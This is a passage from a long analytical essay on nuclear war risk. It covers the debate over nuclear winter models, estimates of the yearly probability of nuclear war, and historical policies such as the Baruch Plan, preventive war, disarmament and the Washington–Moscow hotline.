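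The number of deaths depends heavily on what people do with the remaining food. Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers divert half of their livestock grain to people. They also assumed that each country gives a bare subsistence ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. Rationing this way minimizes deaths within a country, and real governments might do worse.

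The trade assumption matters most in the smaller wars. In the same model, stopping trade without a war leaves about 350 million people, or 5% of the population, without enough food from their own country. That is more than the 255 million in the 5 Tg case, where diverting livestock grain offsets some of the loss. Much of the estimated famine after a small regional war therefore comes from the halt in trade. Even after the 47 Tg war, the world would still produce enough for everyone if people ate all the grain now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the globe. The estimate of 2.5 billion deaths in that case rests partly on a prediction that people would not do all of this. With 150 Tg, there would be too little food however people shared it.

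The model left out some ways people could adapt, such as planting hardier crops, moving farms to warmer land, and eating mushrooms, seaweed or industrially grown protein. It also left out some important dangers, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination and ultraviolet damage to crops. Nobody knows which set of omissions matters more. Xia's team doubted that people could make all the necessary changes before the second year, when most of the famine deaths would occur.

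A more basic limitation is that they took the amount of soot as given, so their results cannot show whether the fires would deliver that much. They also ran only one climate simulation for each war scenario with more than 5 Tg of soot.

### The challenge from Los Alamos

The strongest evidence that a regional nuclear war might not cause a nuclear winter came from Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first nuclear weapons. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018) simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke from the 100-bomb war between India and Pakistan, instead of assuming 5 Tg of soot at a chosen height. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 km, so the weather soon removed much of it. The effect on global surface temperature was much smaller than in earlier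 studies and was significant only in the first five years. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

Reisner's team also ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot placed between about 9 and 13 km, and got effects similar to those in earlier work. Reisner's team and Mills's team therefore agree on what the soot does once it is high enough, but disagree about whether the fires would put it there. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because both teams used the same climate model.

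Alan Robock, who helped lead the revival, replied with two colleagues in 2019. According to Hess, they objected that Reisner's team had never simulated a firestorm. Reisner's team had simulated a fire in a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to choose a foreign city as its target. Robock calculated that the suburb's fuel load was below 1 gram per square centimetre, less than a tenth of the load in any of the 100 South Asian urban areas in the earlier studies. Robock's group also criticized the simulation for using dry, stable air, which ruled out the extra lift from condensing moisture, and for simulating only 40 minutes of fire, whereas the wartime fires burned for hours.

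In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and three colleagues conceded that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, and agreed that the effect of moisture needed more research. But they argued that a firestorm was unlikely in dense South Asian cities because concrete buildings burn poorly and their rubble would smother the fire. They thought a short simulation was enough because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere is released early in a fire.

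Reisner's team also tested heavier fuel loads. Hess reports that raising the load to 4 grams per square centimetre roughly doubled the soot, while 72 grams increased it only about sixfold, because the fires ran short of oxygen. Six times 3.7 Tg is about 22 Tg, well above what Mills's team had assumed. But Reisner's team had counted all the burned fuel as soot, which they thought overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. With that correction, even the heaviest load would produce at most about 2 Tg.

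Researchers at Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, then examined the same war. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the soot into a different climate model. When the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre, the soot soon left the atmosphere and did not affect the average global climate. When 100 simultaneous fires each burned 16 grams per square centimetre and behaved like historical firestorms, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

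This result helps explain the earlier disagreement, since low fuel loads lead to something like the Los Alamos result and high ones to a shorter-lived version of what Robock's side found. Toon's team had estimated loads of about 13 to 95 grams per square centimetre for the 50 leading urban targets in each country, which would put most of them in the dangerous range. But those figures include all the fuel present, while Wagman's team counted only the fuel that burns, and rubble could keep much of it from burning. A survey of buildings in Karachi and Mumbai, together with experiments on how collapsed concrete buildings burn, might do more to settle this dispute than another climate model.

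Reisner, Mills and Wagman all modelled a regional war with small bombs, so their results can't show whether the war people feared during the Cold War would have caused a nuclear winter. That war would have involved thousands of weapons, many of them far more powerful. The stratosphere also begins lower at the latitude of Hamburg, at about 11 km, than over India and Pakistan, where it begins at 16 to 19 km. Smoke that stops at 12 km would therefore be in the stratosphere over northern Germany but still among the clouds over Delhi. Hess does mention one result that makes a nuclear winter seem less likely. Reisner said in a 2019 seminar that his recent simulations of a 100-kiloton explosion over Los Angeles or Chicago had not produced a firestorm.

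### What the National Academies declined to conclude

The National Academies published their report in June 2025. The committee, which had access to classified information, reviewed computer models of the smoke from nuclear fires. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate the cooling or deaths that any particular war would cause. Its instructions excluded fallout.

The committee concluded that uncertainty grows at each step from the explosions to the effects on society, and that researchers do not yet know enough to estimate the outcome precisely. It found the largest gaps in research on fires and their smoke, and on how people would respond. It recommended that several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

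It also proposed smaller wars for future study. The largest involves 2,000 warheads and the regional war 150, assuming that each country would use about half its stockpile. In the largest war Xia's team modeled, 4,400 weapons hit cities, which is more than all the nuclear-armed states combined now have deployed. Their 150 Tg case is therefore too large to be a central estimate for a war today. It is less extreme for the 1980s, when arsenals were at their peak.

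The uncertainty in the report does not support Teller's position, because the committee did not call nuclear winter unlikely, and ignorance about fuel and smoke leaves room for worse outcomes as well as milder ones. Ross reports that existing research largely agrees that the globe would cool substantially if large amounts of soot rose high enough. He also notes that the Defense Department's assessments had covered only the prompt effects of nuclear weapons, such as blast and local fallout. This gives some support to Lewis and colleagues, who suspected that official planners understated what a war would do.

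Ross thinks institutional interests help explain the scientific dispute. He argues that the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons benefit from an aggressive nuclear strategy, and that a first strike makes no sense if the smoke from the enemy's cities would starve the attacker. He says scientists at these laboratories have mostly doubted severe cooling, while those at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted it. He grants that neither side was politically neutral. Sagan openly used nuclear winter to argue against a first-strike strategy.

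The published results don't fit this account as well as Ross suggests. Livermore is a weapons laboratory, yet Wagman's team found cooling when the fires were intense enough. The Los Alamos team reported that their climate model reproduced the earlier findings when they placed the soot high in the atmosphere. Ross also complains that the weapons scientists do not collaborate with their civilian colleagues, but in 2019 Reisner asked a leading civilian research centre for help in reducing the uncertainties. Interests may well influence which fuel load a team considers reasonable when nobody has measured it, which is a reason to want better data, but they are a poor guide to which team is right.

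Newer studies have begun to cover the range between 5 and 150 Tg of soot, which earlier research had often neglected. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, a December 2025 preprint by Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, uses a Canadian climate model to simulate 12 to 24 Tg over the United States and Russia. Cheung and colleagues note that in 1990 the TTAPS scientists considered 20 to 290 Tg plausible for a full war between NATO and the Soviet bloc, so the preprint's largest case is near the bottom of that range.

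Doubling the soot from 12 to 24 Tg more than doubled the long-term cooling, because thicker smoke heated up more and rose higher. In the sixth to fifteenth years after the war, the world was on average about 0.2 °C colder with 12 Tg and 0.6 °C colder with 24 Tg. With 12 Tg, the first summer was slightly warmer than normal because the hot smoke layer sent heat down to the surface. The model represents the stratosphere only coarsely and became unstable above about 40 Tg, so these figures are provisional. But if this behaviour holds in other models, a few more burning cities could do disproportionate harm, and researchers could not estimate the effects of a smaller war by scaling down the 150 Tg results.

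Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, describes another simulation, by University of Exeter researchers, of a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cools by about 1 °C in the first year, with drops of up to 5 °C in parts of Russia and 4 °C in parts of the United States, and the disruption lasts about six years. About 40% of the long-lived radioactive material carried with the soot falls in the Southern Hemisphere. This study, too, starts with 5 Tg of soot already in the stratosphere, so it adds detail about the consequences but does not test the step that Reisner disputed.

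The United Nations has set up a scientific panel to examine the effects of nuclear war, and its report is due in 2027. Ross writes that it will be the UN's first such study since 1988, and that China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for it. The United States abstained.

### Extinction, collapse and ruin

Even the worst case in Xia's table does not come close to extinction. About 1.4 billion people would still have food after two years, before subtracting those killed by the explosions. That is more people than were alive in 1800. Many of them would live in South Asia and the Southern Hemisphere, far from most of the targets. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would badly damage humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Extinction would then require a further disaster, such as a lethal pandemic, while the survivors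 were weak.

The case for taking extinction more seriously rests partly on a comparison between nuclear winter and the asteroid impact of 66 million years ago. CISAC's notice for Toon's lecture makes this comparison and says that deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. The impact had physically similar but more extreme effects and wiped out about 75% of known species, which shows that a sudden change of this kind can destroy species worldwide. It is weaker evidence about humans, who can store grain, burn fuel and move, and some scholars think human populations could survive even an impact on that scale. More recent evidence also suggests that humanity was not nearly wiped out by the eruption of the volcano Toba 74,000 years ago, contrary to what researchers once believed.

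Global collapse is much easier to imagine. *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that even a limited exchange could cause failures far beyond the blast zones. Food, water, energy, trade and finance systems depend closely on one another and are built for efficiency, with little in reserve. A country with enough grain could still go hungry without diesel to transport it. No study has measured how likely this is, but it is hard to see how the United States, Russia and China could keep functioning after a war that cut their food supplies by 99%.

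Far less is known about whether civilization could recover, although the question of ruin depends on it. One precedent is the arrival of European diseases in the Americas, which killed 90% of the indigenous population by an estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. The peoples survived, but the Aztec and Inca states did not. The comparison is imperfect because those states were also conquered, and survivors of a nuclear war would not face invaders from an undamaged continent. Australia and New Zealand might keep working cities, universities and libraries, which would greatly help them rebuild. But they would lose most of their suppliers of fuel, medicines and machine parts, and might have to take in many refugees.

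On this evidence, Kahn was probably right that the weapons of 1960 could not destroy all human life. His belief that a country could survive and recover from a war seems more doubtful, because he wrote before anyone had described nuclear winter and so could not have allowed for ten years of failed harvests. Russell and Einstein's more cautious warning still holds for a full-scale war of the Cold War kind, though for different reasons from the ones they gave.

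It follows that the chance of nuclear war is not the right number to put into the ruin argument. If w is the yearly chance of a general war and q is the chance that such a war would be ruin, the yearly chance of ruin is

p = w × q

Nobody has a reliable figure for q, the chance that a general war would cause ruin. If we invent a value of 10% and assume a 1% yearly chance of war, then p, the yearly chance of ruin, is 0.1%. The chance of getting through a century without ruin is then about 90%, compared with 37% for getting through it without a general war. A war that killed billions and still left a path to recovery would be worth great sacrifices to prevent, but the case for preventing it would rest on the number of deaths, and people could weigh that case against the costs and risks of prevention. The strict ruin argument applies only to the risk of a war from which nobody would recover.

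## How likely nuclear war has been, and what survival shows

Researchers have two main ways to estimate w, the yearly chance of nuclear war. One is to ask which values of w would make 81 years without a nuclear war surprising. The other is to multiply how often crises and false alarms have occurred by the chance that each would escalate. Few researchers have tried either, and their estimates often describe different events. Some cover only a war that starts with a false alarm, and others only a war that could end humanity, so two estimates can differ tenfold without contradicting each other.

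### What 81 years without war can show

The simplest way to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war is to divide the number of nuclear wars by the number of years. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) counts the Second World War as the only nuclear war in 72 years, which gives a rate of 1 in 72 a year, but rejects that result. In 1945 only one country had the bomb and could use it without fear of nuclear retaliation, so that war is a poor guide to later ones. Leaving it out gives a rate of zero, which is no better as an estimate.

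Observing no nuclear wars in 81 years still sets an upper limit on w. If w were above about 3.6%, the chance of going that long without one would be below 5%, which is low enough to reject such values by a common statistical standard. The record sets no lower limit, because a long peace is expected if w is tiny.

Bayes's theorem makes fuller use of the same evidence. It starts with several possible values of w and gives each a weight, called the prior, for how plausible it seemed beforehand. It then multiplies each weight by the chance of 81 peaceful years at that value, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

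new weight = prior weight × (1 − w)^81 ÷ the sum of these products

With equal prior weights on three values, the results are:

| Yearly chance of war | Weight before | Chance of 81 years without war | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% | 92% | 64% |
| 1% | 33% | 44% | 31% |
| 3% | 33% | 8% | 6% |

The highest of the three values loses most of its weight, but 1% a year is still quite possible. The new weights lower the average from about 1.4% to 0.5% a year.

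The answer depends on the starting weights. A pessimist who gives the same three values 10%, 30% and 60% ends with about 33%, 48% and 18%, and an average of 1.1% a year. An optimist who starts with 80%, 15% and 5% ends with about 91%, 8% and 1%, and an average of 0.2%. Accounting for the peaceful years roughly halves both averages, so the pessimist's is still more than five times the optimist's.

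The peaceful years are also weak evidence about how low w might be, because they are only 8% more probable if w is 0.01% than if it is 0.1%. Someone who agrees with Mueller that the danger was always very small therefore needs other evidence, such as his evidence about Soviet intentions.

The record counts against the most confident forecasts of nuclear war. Anyone who was 95% sure in 1945 that nuclear war would come within 50 years was in effect assuming a risk of about 5.8% a year. If the risk had stayed at that level, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be under 1%. But if it was 5.8% a year for the first 20 years and close to zero afterwards, the chance would be about 30%. So the absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show that people were wrong to be so afraid in the 1950s.

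### Wars that nobody could have recorded

A selection effect complicates this reasoning, because only survivors can examine the record. If every nuclear war killed everyone, any historian alive in 2026 would find 81 years without one, whether w was 0.1% or 3%. That record would then be no evidence about w, and the three weights in the table should stay at a third each.

However, most nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. Suppose that one war in ten left nobody, which is a high figure given how hard it would be to kill everyone. For a historian who is alive, the chance of finding no war in the record is then

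((1 − w) ÷ (1 − 0.1w))^81

where the division allows for the fact that no war has wiped out the historians. The weights in the table become 61%, 32% and 7% instead of 64%, 31% and 6%. The selection effect is real, but it barely changes the estimate.

Baum and colleagues take it more seriously. They note that after a large war most people alive today would not be here to consider the question. How to reason from one's own existence is disputed, including whether the estimate should depend on the number of survivors or only on whether there are any. They also suggest that even a smaller war would have left people with different theories of international relations. That is a good reason to be cautious about theories that credit deterrence with the peace, since scholars have judged them knowing how the Cold War ended.

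### Estimates from crises and false alarms

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, published an early estimate from incidents in 2008. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained it for students. He considered only crises over Cuba and multiplied four numbers:

6% × 1/3 × (10% to 50%) × (10% to 50%) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year

The 6% is the yearly chance of an event that could set off such a crisis. Hellman counted three such events in 50 years: the American missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, which gives the factor of one-third. The other two factors are the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the chance that such use leads to full-scale war.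 Hellman called the result a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war.

The last two factors cannot be calculated from the historical record. For the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, Hellman had Kennedy's estimate of between one in three and even, and Bundy's of about 1 in 100. He discounted Bundy's because the president's advisers had not accounted for the Soviet nuclear torpedoes and battlefield weapons. That is a fair reason to doubt Bundy's estimate, but if Hellman's range began at 1% instead of 10%, the lower end of his result would fall tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

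In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman later put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at around 1% a year, the power of ten between two figures he rejected. He thought 10% was too high because the world had survived 66 years of mutual deterrence. He thought 0.1% was too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before war became likely. At the past rate, that period would include about 15 crises like the one in 1962, and he thought at least one would probably end in nuclear war.

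The argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. In *CMC at 60*, Hellman (2022) put the chance of full-scale war above 10%. If each of 15 crises had a 10% chance of leading to war, the chance of at least one war would be 79%. At Bundy's 1%, it would be only 14%. One crisis every 66 years with a 10% chance of war adds only about 0.15% a year, so most of Hellman's 1% a year must come from lesser crises and accidents, or from major crises with a much higher than 10% chance of war.

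Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch because it mistook a false alarm for an attack. Their model follows a warning up the American chain of conferences and assumes the Russian chain is similar. They took the number of alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983. Their best guess was that a serious crisis, when leaders would be readier to believe a warning, had a 2% chance of starting in any year. Because many inputs were so uncertain, they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing values for those inputs from ranges.

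The median result was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false warning in calm times lowered the median to 0.3%.

The evidence is thinnest for the decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered launching on a false warning, Yeltsin's in 1995, and he did not launch. For a step that had never failed, they started by treating every probability of failure from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases that had ended safely. With one safe case, this gives an average chance of failure of one in three, which seems far too high for a president who receives an ambiguous warning at a time of low tension. They acknowledge that their method is better at producing a range than a best estimate, and that this weakness may be most obvious at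 this step. But they also left out many ways the system could fail, so their total is not necessarily too high.

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the chance of nuclear war from crises and mishaps over the whole Cold War. For Cuba he averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's figures, then lowered the result because no war had followed. He counted all the other crises together as a second Cuba and estimated a 14.3% chance of war from the two. For accidents and false alarms he estimated 34.9%. Together these give 44.3% over 44 years, or 1.3% a year. The figures already take account of the peaceful outcome. By his estimate, if the world went through a similar set of crises and mishaps again, it would have a 44% chance of nuclear war.

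More than half of the estimated risk from mishaps depends on Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Lundgren counted it as the only time a command system had mistaken a mishap for enemy action, because he thought Soviet procedure required Petrov to treat the alarm as real. Without this incident, the chance of war from mishaps falls from 34.9% to 14.6%, and the combined risk falls to about 27%, or 0.7% a year. It's odd to count the alarm as a system failure when the officer responsible for judging it got it right. If Lundgren is wrong about what Petrov's superiors expected of him, the lower estimates are better.

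### Danger or working safeguards

A close call is evidence that something can go wrong and also that something can stop it. Lundgren's calculations include both effects. Leaving out Petrov's alarm greatly lowers the estimate. Leaving out Able Archer, which he treated as three separate chances for a mistake, leaves fewer harmless cases to set against the one he counted as a failure. That raises the estimated chance that an ordinary mishap during a crisis would look like an attack, from 1.4% to 1.7%. The estimated chance of war from mishaps barely changes, falling from 34.9% to 33.2%, so Miles could be entirely right about Able Archer without changing Lundgren's result much.

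The same logic applies to new discoveries. Suppose historians find that there were twice as many false alarms as previously known, and that all of them ended harmlessly. The rate of alarms doubles, but the estimated chance that each one leads to war falls by about half, because twice as many are now known to have ended without war. The product of the two stays roughly the same, so a longer list of incidents is not in itself a good reason to raise w.

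Evidence that an incident left few safeguards in place is a much better reason. Hellman compares nuclear deterrence to the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal accident until July 2000. That month a tyre burst, pierced a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the aircraft down. The fleet's tyres had been failing between 10 and 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. An engineer who traced the steps from burst tyre to fire could have seen the danger before anyone died.

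But engineers had many burst tyres to count and could learn about fuel fires from other aircraft. There is far less evidence about nuclear crises. Hellman suggests that 25% would not be an unreasonable estimate of the chance that the crew of the submarine B-59 would use the torpedo, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. The views of two men in one incident can't support a percentage, especially when witnesses disagree about what happened. Tertrais would presumably choose a much lower number, and no statistical method can show which of them is right.

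### Whether to give a number at all

Baum and colleagues declined to estimate the probability. Their model has 14 scenarios. In six of them, a state faces a real threat, such as a conventional war or a crisis, and strikes first. In the rest, it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun and launches what it thinks is retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is

(rate of threats × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that one leads to a launch)

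They collected 60 historical incidents to help fill in these terms, but thought any probability drawn from them would involve considerable guesswork and would probably be badly wrong. Estimating one would require judging how close each incident came to war, and experts disagree about that.

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects more generally that Bayes's theorem can help people adjust their own estimates but cannot reveal the actual probability that Russian President Vladimir Putin will use a nuclear weapon. On this view, there is also no way to decide whose estimate is right when people with the same information disagree, as the optimist and the pessimist above do.

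Spencer Graves, who based his own estimate on the Cuban crisis and Petrov's alarm, argues that refusing to speculate about the probability means, in practice, treating it as negligible. That goes too far, since governments do take precautions against dangers they have not measured. But some decisions require at least a comparison of dangers. Keeping missiles on high alert, for example, may deter a deliberate attack but make a mistaken launch more likely, so the best alert level depends on which danger is greater. Scouras takes a middle position in *Reflections*, finding that no single method is enough and recommending a combination of case studies, expert judgment and risk models.

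Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, reviewed four estimates and concluded that the chance of nuclear war was probably around 0.1% a year and could be considerably higher. His figure is low given those estimates, since Lundgren's is more than ten times as high and Barrett's median is nine times as high. Another of the four, a 2015 survey of expert opinion by Dennis and Armstrong, gave about 0.05% a year, but only for a war that could cause human extinction. By that estimate, if the chance of any nuclear war were 1% a year, one war in 20 could cause extinction. The forecaster Nate Silver assumed a chance of about 0.35% a year for a large-scale war, which Katzenstein considers not unreasonable and which falls between Beard's figure and Lundgren's.

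An average of between 0.1% and 1% a year since 1945 fits this evidence best, although the evidence doesn't rule out values somewhat outside that range. If the average were below 0.1%, the total risk over all 81 years, including the Cuban crisis, would be less than 8%, which is plausible only if Bundy's estimate of the risk in 1962 was much closer to the truth than Kennedy's. An average above 3% is hard to reconcile with the long peace. Even at 1% a year, the chance of war within 50 years is only 39%, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that nuclear war was more likely than not within a few decades. But it is compatible with a danger that no government would knowingly accept from a power station. Hellman puts the chance of a catastrophic failure at a modern nuclear plant below 0.0001% a year.

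### Whether the past rate still applies

An average over 81 years is a poor guide to any particular year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of the risk in 66 years of deterrence. If so, that month was almost 80 times as dangerous as the average one. Tension makes dangerous incidents more frequent and each one harder to dismiss. A forecaster who does not know when the next crisis will come can reasonably use the average, but should raise the estimate once a crisis begins.

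Much of the data is also old. Barrett and colleagues had to use alarm rates from 1977 to 1983 because NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Warning systems and procedures may have improved since then. Rowan writes in *A Perfect Record* that the safeguards against accidents and mistaken launches have improved but can never remove the risk entirely, and that human error is especially hard to assess. Better safeguards would lower the chance that a single alarm leads to war, but might not offset a rise in the number of crises.

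The number of rivalries has grown too. Bennett expects the most common routes to nuclear use to differ between a world of many small arsenals and the world of two dominant superpowers that lasted until 1990. He counts the 1999 and 2002 crises between India and Pakistan among those in which a state might consider striking first, although neither side could probably have found all the other's weapons.

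Even modest risks add up across several rivalries. If five pairs of rivals each had a 0.2% yearly chance of nuclear war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 1% a year. A war between two countries with small arsenals is less likely to ruin civilization than one between Russia and the United States, so the risk of ruin need not rise in proportion to the risk of war. But Hellman points out that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would create an international crisis, which could draw in the larger powers.

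The risk of nuclear war now seems higher than the average for the quieter years after the Cold War. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes an intense conventional war between two nuclear-armed states as a realistic possibility, given US tensions with China, Russia and North Korea. Katzenstein points to Russia's war in Ukraine, the dispute over Taiwan and China's move away from a minimal nuclear force. He adds that the taboo against nuclear use is fading along with memories of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. Arms treaties have also lapsed, and military stockpiles have begun to grow again.

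None of this shows how large the increase is. No one has used a nuclear weapon in the war in Ukraine, which is some evidence that restraint still works even in a long war on Russia's border. But it is weak evidence about the yearly risk, because the chance of four years without nuclear war is 96% if the risk is 1% a year and 89% if it is 3%.

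## What precaution against nuclear ruin recommended and achieved

The yearly risk of nuclear war may have changed since 1945 partly because of what governments did. But people who feared ruin never agreed on a remedy. Within 20 years, some wanted to build the bomb, some to put it under international control, some to threaten war while only the United States had it, and some to give it up even if other countries kept it. Bertrand Russell supported all of these except building it.

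### One fear, opposite policies

Einstein supported the case for building the bomb in a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted. He warned that a chain reaction in uranium might soon make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. His evidence about Germany was weak. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the son of a senior German official was attached to a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American experiments.

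In March 1940, five years before the first atomic bomb existed, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, set out the full reasoning for deterrence. They thought that no shelter would protect people from such a bomb and that the best answer to a German threat would be a similar bomb. They therefore wanted Britain to start work on one at once, even if it never meant to attack with it.

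They feared that Germany alone would have the bomb. A permanent conquest by Hitler would have come close to ruin, though it would not have ended humanity. Guarding against it meant that the weapon would exist whatever happened to Germany. By 1942 the German army no longer expected a bomb in time for the war, and Allied investigators found evidence of this in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat left the American project after that, and later signed the manifesto with Russell and Einstein, but almost everyone else stayed on the project. In 1947 Einstein told *Newsweek* that he would not have lifted a finger if he had known that Germany would fail.

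Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had a limited effect. Roosevelt's first uranium committee had $6,000 to spend, and the full programme began only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical. The decision to build a bomb was reasonable given what people knew in 1939, but its weakness was that nobody had planned how to stop if the reason for building it disappeared.

International control was meant to prevent an arms race that would end in war. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from the mines to the reactors, and inspect the rest. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs. Days later the Soviet delegate,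 Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the weapons first and negotiate controls afterwards.

Each plan's order of steps left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union had to open its territory and stop its research while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would know how to make more even after destroying them. Gromyko's plan required the United States to give up its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Baruch's insistence on removing the veto made it easier for the Soviet Union to refuse, as did two American bomb tests in the Pacific that July. The UN commission adopted his plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, never approved it. Better terms might not have saved the plan, since Stalin had ordered an all-out effort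 to build a bomb in August 1945. The plan was also risky because a country that cheated successfully could have ended up with the world's only bombs.

### The case for war while only one side had the bomb

Russell admired the Baruch Plan and thought the West should put great pressure on the Soviet Union to accept it. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued in articles, letters and speeches that this pressure should include the threat of war. In a May 1948 letter he predicted that the Soviet army would overrun Western Europe if war came, but he still thought the war worth fighting. He later denied having held such views, then admitted them in a 1959 BBC interview. He said he had expected the Soviet Union to give way, but that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called."

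His reasoning follows from the fear of ruin. The world could recover from a war in which only one side had a few dozen atomic bombs, terrible as it would be, but it might not recover from a war between two heavily armed nuclear powers. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser on American weapons, took the same reasoning further. *Life* magazine reported after his death in 1957 that he had said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The remark is second-hand, but it fits his known belief that war with the Soviet Union was close to inevitable, which would mean that waiting while the enemy grew stronger only made the war worse.

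The argument is much weaker if war is only possible. Suppose that a preventive war would kill L₁ people, that a later nuclear war would kill L₂, and that the preventive war would lower the chance of the later one from a to b. It would save lives on average only if

L₁ < (a − b) × L₂

If a preventive war would kill 20 million people and a later nuclear war 500 million, the preventive war would save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of the later war by more than four percentage points. A risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 22% over 50 years, so a preventive war that removed the danger completely would meet this condition. But a defeated Soviet Union could have restarted its bomb program, and other countries would have learned that only a bomb of their own could protect them. If the chance fell only from 22% to 19%, the preventive war would kill more people than it saved.

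The calculation behind preventive war becomes more dangerous when the war to be prevented would mean ruin. If no gain can make up for ruin, even the smallest reduction in its probability seems to justify millions of certain deaths. The ruin argument therefore does not by itself rule out preventive war. The objection to the policy is that nobody could know whether it would lower the chance of ruin.

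There is also evidence that Russell's threat would have failed. *Just Like Yesterday?* cites a study by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found that nuclear weapons help states deter attacks but not force concessions. Mueller points out that the United States could not get other countries to obey even when it alone had the bomb. An American military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated in 1949 that the planned atomic attack on Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself bring surrender. President Truman's advisers rejected preventive war in 1950.

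By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and Russell changed his recommendation. In 1958 he became the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons whether or not other countries did. He had come to think that even communist domination would be better than a nuclear war, because people could one day recover from tyranny but not from extinction. His critics replied that a disarmed country invites threats, and that a worldwide tyranny might be permanent too.

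A few countries have since given up nuclear weapons. South Africa secretly built six and dismantled them around 1990, when it no longer faced much outside threat. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its soil in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded it. Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so it is unclear how much those weapons could have protected Ukraine. Still, the invasion is unlikely to have encouraged other governments to disarm.

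The nuclear powers instead adopted deterrence. They hoped to avoid both defeat and war, and in return accepted the risk that an error might destroy them within an hour. Deterrence also sets no obvious limit on how many weapons a state needs. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports that Lieber and Press think a state needs a force that no conceivable first strike could destroy. A planner who applies that standard will keep asking for more weapons, and the other side may well see them as preparation for an attack.

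### What changed after Cuba

During the Cuban crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, known as the "hotline". During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to help a damaged American ship and were not joining the war. Nobody knows how Soviet commanders would have reacted without the message, but it addressed the kind of misreading that Kahn had feared.

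A link between leaders could not have helped Savitsky on B-59. In September 1971, the superpowers agreed on a measure more relevant to that problem. They promised to tell each other at once about nuclear accidents and unidentified objects on their warning systems, and to give advance notice of some missile tests. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says the agreement remains in force and describes its purpose as reducing the danger of miscalculation. The agreement does not limit any arsenal. Notice works only if it reaches the people watching the radar, as the Norwegian rocket incident showed in 1995.

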